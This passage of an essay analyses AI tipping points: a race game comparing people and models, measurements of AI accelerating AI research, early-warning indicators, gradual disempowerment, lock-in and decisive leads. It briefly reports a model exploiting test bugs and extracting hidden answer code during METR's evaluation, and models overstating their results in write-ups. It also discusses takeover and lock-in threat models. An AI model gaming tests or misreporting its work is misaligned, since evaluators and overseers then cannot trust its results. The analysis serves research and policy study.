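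People also varied far more in how they played than the AI systems did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its games in three patterns, and Claude Opus 5 played all of its games in two.

Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices appeared to depend on its rival's only because both copies were responding to the same risk. Its change in behaviour as risk rose was closer to the sharp switch in the theory than anything people did. If companies handed such decisions to AI systems like this one, a race might have a sharper threshold than the human experiment suggests.

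Changing one sentence in the instructions to describe the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. The models' choices therefore reflect their instructions more than any settled attitude to safety. But language models don't always respond to descriptions like this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' play.

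It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, and depended on which letter stood for which word. Anyone using language models to study AI races should first test whether those same models understand the race.

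### From £2 to companies and states

Small-stakes games are good at exposing false assumptions about behaviour. The human experiment is substantial evidence against models in which a slightly higher risk suddenly makes everyone careful, at least if ordinary people are making the choices. It also gives some evidence that visible restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely.

We can't use these games to locate the thresholds for real companies. A company's leaders have months to decide, advisers to consult and far more than £2 at stake, which could make them more careful or more determined to win. They also answer to investors, and a state's leaders answer to generals and voters.

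The experiment also limits setbacks to winners, so a player can avoid all risk by deliberately finishing second. When the maximum risk is 90%, the theory's recommended strategy is very close to this. A player who starts safe against an unsafe rival and then copies its moves stays half a step behind and never faces the risk. In a real AI race, coming second would not protect a company from the winner's disaster.

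In a better experiment, both players would lose their earnings if a disaster occurred, and some players would be randomly assigned a rival who visibly switches to safe moves partway through. Comparing those players' next moves with the moves of players whose rivals did not switch would directly measure how much restraint one side's decision can cause.

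## Measuring how near a threshold is

Knowing where a threshold lies is of little use without knowing how far away it is. An indicator is a quantity that people can observe now and use to judge how near a threshold is. There are many candidate indicators for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, though companies keep the best data to themselves. There are hardly any for the race between developers.

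### Code, research work and the length of tasks

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to find and one of the least useful. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company first released its coding tool. The share can't go above 100%, so it has little room left to rise, however much more AI contributes.

The amount of code has no such limit. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this increase makes a researcher there more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the older code and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

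The share of research work that AI does is closer to the quantity used in models of the research loop. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these readings reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, the pattern many technologies follow as they spread, passes 50% by early October 2026 and 90% by January 2027. We can't tell from two readings which curve is right. The share also depends on what counts as a piece of work, so a company could raise it by giving AI thousands of small jobs.

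Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to make the counting less arbitrary. It split the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but repeating them every few months would show which tasks AI still can't do. Those tasks matter most because they would delay a loop in which AI did everything else.

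Another indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the best models' time horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. This is probably the best-known trend in AI, and it has become harder to extend. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks. It adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a time horizon of 59 minutes, despite succeeding on nearly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

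Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

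Spending is harder to fake. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 a year, as much as many engineers earn. The share of a research budget that goes to AI labour is evidence about the loop, if the company spends its money where it does most good. If that share is 10%, the company is acting as if 10% more AI labour would add about 1% to its research effort. No developer publishes this share.

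### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

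The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
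| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

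METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's contribution. METR also thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

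Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that researchers would need roughly a tenfold speed-up, after allowing for some uncertainty in these figures and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

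If such gains compound, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate can't show whether they do. Progress over the year would average 1.9 times the old rate if the pace jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, or if it climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8. Only the steady climb would suggest a feedback loop that is getting stronger. To tell the two apart, METR would need scores from more models over a longer period, and it warns that models already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests.

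Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts, estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible but also serves its own interests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that on trust. METR did disclose that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

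The assessment still deserves a good deal of weight. METR saw the redacted data, could say openly that there were redactions, and gave a range wide enough to include a modest speed-up. The result also surprised well-informed people, which gives it some further weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

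Companies' own summaries can hide how near a threshold is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its safety policy treats as a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Both statements are accurate, but readers could not tell from the public one that the company was 1.5% short of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

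### A test of invention

Epoch AI got a much less dramatic result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI can invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They gave the problem to models that had never seen the paper describing the method, and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had done.

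*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies, each on an unpublished research question. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had set the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A laboratory can move twice as fast because AI writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs, while people still have most of the good ideas. Also, the models Epoch AI tested were public, and developers have stronger ones they have not released.

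Epoch AI's test may set too high a standard, because the researchers chose a method that worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to several human researchers who hadn't seen the answer either. If their median result were also about 15%, we would learn very little from the test about how far AI is from replacing them. The test also uses only one problem, and another could easily give 5% or 60%.

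Even so, the result is evidence that AI research had not been fully automated by October 2026. The threshold at r = 1 assumes full automation, so a company could double its pace and still be well short of it. This is why tests of invention are useful, and other groups should repeat Epoch AI's with many more methods.

### How much stronger the loop would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to turn measurements like these into a distance from the threshold. This is the model by nine economists that Naam's sceptical estimate draws on. It follows one trip round the loop:

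1. Better software makes models more capable. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. More capable models increase research effort by some percentage for each point.
3. More research effort produces better software. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1, so it takes a tripling of effort to keep software improving at the same rate after its efficiency has tripled.

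The loop therefore sustains itself if 7 points are enough to triple research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had close to no effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a gain of a little under 0.6, below the threshold of 1.

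The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts it and suggests that a third party survey the staff instead. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how AI affects their own productivity. A 2025 METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

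Other estimates of the productivity gain give very different answers when we put them through the same calculation:

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Source of the estimate | Gain per point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | High end of the same survey | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview | 9% | 0.56 |
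| 10 times | Cotra's estimate for Anthropic | 14% | 0.94 |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, on internal models | 16% | 1.01 |

The last two rows describe newer models, which probably score higher than Opus 4.8, so spreading their gains over more points would lower both figures. Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak would mean a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times, which looks low for Anthropic given METR's assessment.

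Two other assumptions matter about as much. The table counts only researchers' productivity as research effort, but experiments matter too. If labour is only half of research effort, every loop gain in the table falls by half, and even a twelvefold productivity gain leaves the loop well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they cite another estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate would roughly double every loop gain and put even the fourfold row above 1.

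The average over 16 points also hides the trend. If staff went from a fourfold gain to a twelvefold one, and the newest models are less than about 7 points ahead of Mythos Preview, then each of the latest points was worth more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to each point to keep rising. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough was reasonable in September 2026, but it could be out of date within a few model releases.

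A developer could narrow this range with little effort by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, then comparing how much each half achieved. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to run such a trial. They also want to know how fast software efficiency is growing, how research budgets divide between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They could find no data on AI labour's share of the budget. For the rest, they had to combine scattered estimates, such as staff numbers growing two- to threefold a year and OpenAI using 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

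### Signs of pressure between rivals

Nobody has made a comparable attempt to measure how near developers are to the point where they stop holding back. The results of Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on how fast firms move relative to safety work and on how long they can hide a new AI model, which suggests looking at both.

**Testing time** is the number of days between the end of training and release. If it shrinks while models become more capable, safety work is probably falling behind. But developers rarely announce when training ends, and testing can also get shorter because AI now runs many of the tests.

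**Release intervals** are useful mainly because they are public. On their own they are weak evidence of haste, because a company can split one large improvement into three small releases or name a minor update as if it were a major one.

**Hidden lead** is how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The evidence here is slightly better. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's speed-up looked like 1.7 times before METR included the latest internal models, and 1.9 times afterwards. OpenAI's spending per researcher jumped in late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Willison wrote this on 6 September, after the release, so if the guess is right, OpenAI had the model for at most about six weeks before its rivals could see it.

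A fourth indicator would be the share of its computing that a company uses for safety. METR planned to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. Pressure from rivals may have had nothing to do with that decision, but the most detailed outside study of a frontier developer therefore contains no findings on how the company divides its computing between safety and capability.

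Even good data on these quantities would measure only speed, not whether one company's haste causes another's. To test for that effect, researchers would have to compare how long a company tests its models after a rival's surprise release with how long it tests them at other times. Suppose testing usually takes four weeks, with a standard deviation of about two weeks, and is one week shorter under pressure. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 63 releases under pressure and 63 at other times. Five developers with six major releases a year each would need more than four years to produce those 126 releases, and the answer might come too late to use.

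### Systems that are slow to recover

Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that needs no detailed model of the threshold. It relies on critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery of some systems as gradual change brings them near a tipping point. In the simplest description, x is how far the system is from its resting state, and at each step it keeps a fraction φ of that distance and receives a new random push:

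x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + noise

The fraction φ acts like the loop gain g, and the resting state stops being stable when φ reaches 1. Researchers can estimate φ from ordinary records because it is also the correlation between one reading and the next. After five steps, 3% of a disturbance remains if φ is 0.5, and 59% remains if φ is 0.9.

Disturbances that fade slowly pile up, so the system also wanders further from its resting state. Its variance is

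variance of the noise ÷ (1 − φ²)

In a model where each value is φ times the previous one plus independent noise, the variance of the values is 1.33 times that of the noise when φ is 0.5, and 5.26 times when φ is 0.9. Rising correlation between successive values and rising variance together are therefore the standard warning signs that a threshold is near.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually reorganized the food web of a small American lake by adding largemouth bass over three years. They used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. In climate records, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) found that successive values became more correlated before eight abrupt shifts in the distant past.

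Records of past collapses are weaker evidence for warning signs than they seem, because researchers chose them knowing how they ended. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated populations that collapsed purely by chance and found that they also tended to show warning signs beforehand. Studying only collapses therefore makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Some of the most dramatic climate shifts of the last ice age may also have been chance shocks that gave no warning.

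Predicting a date is harder still. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used warning signs in sea temperatures to estimate when the Atlantic current discussed by Kopp and colleagues would collapse, and got a range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated the estimate with other data and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

The method suits AI even less well. It is designed for systems that fluctuate around a resting state, but AI capability has been rising for as long as anyone has measured it. A steady rise makes each reading resemble the last, which produces high correlation even when no threshold is near. Analysts can subtract the trend first, but the result then depends on which trend they subtract. Tests also change every year or two as models master the old ones.

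The records are also too short. Five years of quarterly readings give 20 data points. If the estimated correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which covers both a system that recovers almost immediately and one close to tipping. The method also gives no warning of rate-induced tipping, which may be the most likely kind for AI.

Testing time may be an exception, because it has something like a normal level. If a company rushed one release to answer a rival, we could see how much of the lost testing time it restored for the next. A company that used to restore all of it and now restores only half may be close to abandoning its old standard. A handful of releases would be too few to prove this statistically, but the company's board could check after every rushed launch how much testing time was restored.

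### How often an alarm is right

Even a good indicator can give mostly false alarms. Suppose AI development has a 5% chance of being close to a tipping point in any given quarter, and an indicator detects 80% of the real cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. About 70% of its alarms would then be false.

Out of 1,000 such quarters, 50 are close to a tipping point, and the indicator raises an alarm in 40 of them. It also raises an alarm in 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. When there is no alarm, the chance that a tipping point is close falls from 5% to about 1%.

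Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the real cases the indicator misses. If the indicator detected every real case, an alarm would be right 34% of the time. If it still detected only 80% of them but its false-alarm rate fell to 2%, an alarm would be right 68% of the time.

A second indicator can help as much. If two indicators with the original error rates both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance that the alarm is right rises to 77%. The current indicators of AI research are far from independent. The staff surveys, code figures and test scores all come from Anthropic, and a flaw in the Epoch index would affect both METR's estimate and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI's invention test adds more than another survey would, because it can fail in different ways.

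The 5% starting chance in this example is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has a record of past tipping points in AI development to calculate it from. The same alarm is right about 7% of the time if the starting chance is 1%, and 67% of the time if it is 20%. Two people who agree on the indicator's error rates can therefore reasonably disagree about whether an alarm is probably right.

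## Testing whether the change would be abrupt and lasting

Even a correct warning doesn't show how much crossing the threshold would matter. The change might come slowly enough for people to adjust, or someone might be able to undo it. Because a tipping point need not be abrupt, a claim fails the test for abruptness only if there is no threshold, meaning that each further push has about the same effect as the last.

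### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will change society gradually. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but took decades to spread. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into four stages. Developers find a new method, companies build products with it, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the lab reaches the rest of society slowly.

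If AI suddenly became able to do 100 new kinds of work, and each year organisations took up a tenth of those they weren't yet using, they would use 10 after one year, 41 after five and 65 after ten. The change would be much more abrupt if better AI also sped up adoption. If organisations took up half of the remainder each year, they would use 50 after one year and 97 after five. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up adoption this much, because many of the obstacles have nothing to do with the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the delay is very costly.

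They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that counting everyone with access can overstate use.

The argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but much weaker for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. That loop needs only a few companies to adopt AI, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they can do so within months. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

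In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change to misuse AI, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. They want governments to invest in defending hospitals, schools and power grids, which would make misuse less damaging whichever model the attackers used. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

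How abrupt a change is also depends on who has to respond to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years, while people think and meet no faster than before. That would be like living through an ordinary century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that a series of large changes may be a better picture than a single jump. A series gives people more chances to correct a mistake, but a parliament might still be debating the first change when the third arrives if they come quickly.

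### Losing control without a visible jump

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes what an AI system can do from the power people give it. People could in principle keep even a very capable system under close supervision, but they might not continue to do so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, their votes and spending count for less, and these institutions probably stop serving them well. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each company or government only has to pick the cheaper or faster option, and those that refuse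 lose ground to rivals.

The usual statistics might look healthy for most of this time. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. If the government makes up for falling wages by handing out the profits from AI, citizens become more dependent on the government just as it is coming to need them less.

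This process could have a threshold that nobody sees. Suppose each point of human influence lost in the economy, the state or culture leads to the loss of another 0.35 points in each of the three. Someone who studied only the economy would find a loop gain of 0.35 and expect a one-point loss to grow to about 1.5 points. But the three together have a gain of 3 × 0.35, or 1.05, so each round of losses is larger than the last. If the figure were 0.32 instead, the joint gain would be 0.96, and the total loss would level off at 25 points. Yet after the first loss and two rounds of consequences, the totals would be 3.15 and 2.88 points, a difference too small for any survey to detect.

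These numbers are invented, but the problem would arise in any set of linked systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some things to measure, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. Any of these could serve as a state variable, but finding the value at which it becomes dangerous would be much harder.

### Whether people would push back

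Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would notice what was happening and fight it. On this view, gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. New technology has often met organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023.

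The expectation of superintelligence could even set off political conflict well before anyone builds it, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. People's reactions to a prediction of runaway AI could then stop it from coming true. Countries would also react differently. The European Union's welfare states might absorb job losses better than America, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI futures to branch, reverse or jump instead of following one smooth path.

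A scenario without serious opposition is certainly incomplete, but Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and that governments with advanced AI might detect and suppress unrest before it became a threat. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would have to be. Jedlička also accepts that events could largely follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

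In the example with three linked systems, resistance that prevented a tenth of each further loss would lower the joint gain from 1.05 to about 0.95, which is enough to stop the runaway. So the resistance might not have to be very strong. But it would have to come early, while a strike can still hurt a company and a government still needs its soldiers, and that is also when there is the least visible harm to protest. Anyone who relies on a public backlash to prevent a tipping point should explain why it would come in time.

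### The climate dispute over the term

Climate scientists disagree about whether the phrase "tipping point" helps people deal with the danger. Kopp and colleagues think it mostly doesn't. They object that it suggests a single definite threshold, and they argue that thresholds this uncertain and abstract are bad at prompting action and useless for setting targets. They also think people confuse these thresholds with political targets such as 1.5 °C of warming, a limit that governments negotiated and that doesn't mark any known abrupt change in the climate.

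An experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) gives this argument some support. Groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a large shared loss. They usually succeeded when they knew how much was enough, and almost always failed when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

Defenders of the term, such as Timothy Lenton, who led the *Global Tipping Points* assessment, reply that it describes a real danger that smooth projections leave out. If an ice sheet would keep collapsing after temperatures fell again, a planner who assumes that damage rises and falls with warming will underestimate the harm caused by delay. Lenton also uses the idea to look for cases where a small intervention could speed up the spread of clean technology.

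Both sides have a point, because a concept can be good for analysing a system and bad for getting people to agree on what to do about it. A treaty that required AI developers to stay below "the tipping point" would give them the same vague target that Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed to meet. A definite limit that everyone can observe would probably work better, even if it were somewhat arbitrary, as long as it was well short of the suspected threshold.

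### AI that preserves its goals

A claim can also fail if people could undo the change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that they might not be able to. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any mental work that people can. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die, their successors want other things, and later generations reinterpret the founding rules. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and replace any system that departed from them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it were also powerful enough to defend itself, although that doesn't make this outcome likely.

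Storing the goals reliably is the easy part of making them last. Suppose each copy of the goals has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and every year the system resets all the copies to the majority version. With three copies, the original would survive for about 3,400 years on average. With five it would survive for about 100,000 years, and with 11 for about two billion. This works only if the errors are independent. If the goals lead to something absurd in a situation that nobody foresaw, every copy has the same flaw, so the resets would preserve it and could lock in an outcome the founders didn't want.

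No government in history has come anywhere near these timescales. Suppose a typical regime has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, which gives it an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If AI removed nine-tenths of that risk by preventing coups, succession crises and revolts, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below 0.00007%, so almost every other cause of collapse, including war and natural disaster, would have to disappear too.

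History is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that lock-in would last millions of years. It is a weaker reason to doubt lock-in for several centuries, because AI might prevent many of the things that brought down past regimes, and even 350 years of lock-in would outlast everyone alive today.

### A lead that becomes decisive

An institution also has to reach a position where nobody can challenge it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, or by AI itself. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

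The obvious objection is that rivals catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly for private companies, so nobody can keep the important methods secret for long. In 2026 they still judged openly available models to be only months behind the best closed ones. The computing cost of a fixed AI workload also falls at least fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

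But the advantage a lead of a few months gives depends on whether progress is accelerating. Suppose a leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. At the end of that doubling, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If AI does all the research and r, the returns to research effort, is 1.5, the same six-month lead makes the leader's software more than 8 times as efficient as the rival's by the end of the tenth doubling. If r is 0.8, the leader's software is only about 7% more efficient at that point. A temporary lead is therefore much more dangerous if AI research is past its own threshold.

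Copying would greatly reduce the danger. If the rival were only one month behind, the leader's advantage at the end of the tenth doubling would be about 1.6 times instead of 8. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good one as long as ideas and models keep spreading. It would be much weaker if the leader stopped releasing its best models, or if the rivals knew the methods but couldn't get the chips. Even then, to defeat its rivals, the leader would have to turn its better software into weapons, money or political control before they caught up.

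### Governments that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Such governments can listen to their citizens less, because they don't need money from most of them. AI could remove two other checks on government. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and officials can apply a bad law leniently. If AI does their jobs, the government no longer needs their consent.

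Iran shows how much these checks can matter. In the late 1970s, the Shah had enormous oil revenues and a large army. Strikes by oil workers cut off much of the money, and the monarchy fell in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral. Oil revenue had made the Shah less dependent on taxpayers, but he still needed workers and soldiers. A government with automated oil fields and an automated army would have been much harder to remove.

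In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AGI will bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need officials who can refuse orders, which would weaken this route to lock-in considerably. But a ruler might need to replace only the officials whose refusal could bring down the government.

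### How to test a claim

Comparing the effects of equal steps can show whether a change is smooth. A ministry could hand over another 10% of its casework to AI each quarter and record how long its staff need to correct a sample of bad decisions. If the time rises by about a day with each step, there is no sign of a threshold so far. If it rises by one day, then two, then five, some feedback is probably at work, and the ministry should find out what it is before taking the next step. Even a smooth record is weak evidence about later steps, as the sudden jump in Granovetter's crowd shows.

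The best evidence that people can undo a change is a case where someone has already undone it on a small scale. Which small-scale reversal to try depends on how the change would become locked in.

| Route to lock-in | Observation that would show it can be undone | Cost to record |
|---|---|---|
| AI that preserves its goals | Outsiders change one of the system's goals in a trial, and the change lasts | Time taken, and how many people had to agree |
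| A lead that becomes decisive | Rivals match the leader's new abilities before it can use them to shut the rivals out | Money and chips the rivals needed to catch up |
| Governments that no longer need people | A strike or a refusal by staff still forces the government to negotiate | Income lost by the people who refused, and any punishment they faced |

Reversing a change requires people who are willing to do it as well as able. A company that makes most of its profit from an AI system may have a working off switch and never use it, so an estimate of how hard the change is to reverse should include whatever it would take to persuade or compel the company.

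The trend in how hard it is to go back matters more than any single measurement. Suppose a company practises running its most important operations without AI, and getting them working again takes two days in January, four in April and eight in July. The company could survive about 60 days of disruption. If the time keeps doubling every quarter, it will pass 60 days the following April, so after the July exercise the company has about nine months left in which it could survive going back.

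## Estimating how much a decision would change

A threshold can be close, and the change beyond it lasting, while a particular decision does almost nothing about either. To estimate what a decision would change, someone has to compare two futures, at most one of which will happen. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Describe the path without the decision. This means what would otherwise have happened, which may differ from what is happening now.
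2. Change one input and hold the rest fixed. If a company announces four measures together, each needs its own comparison.
3. Let the rivals respond. They may copy the decision, ignore it or take advantage of it.
4. Compare the two outcomes, and estimate how uncertain the difference between them is.

The difference between two paths is often much less uncertain than either path. For example, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and varies how quickly AI gets better at judging which research results have real value. Changing that one assumption moves the arrival of AI that outdoes top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. If a decision would delay this arrival by four weeks in the fast case and two weeks in the slow one, comparing each case with and without the decision gives a delay of two to four weeks, even though the arrival date is uncertain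 by 20 months.

### What Anthropic decided

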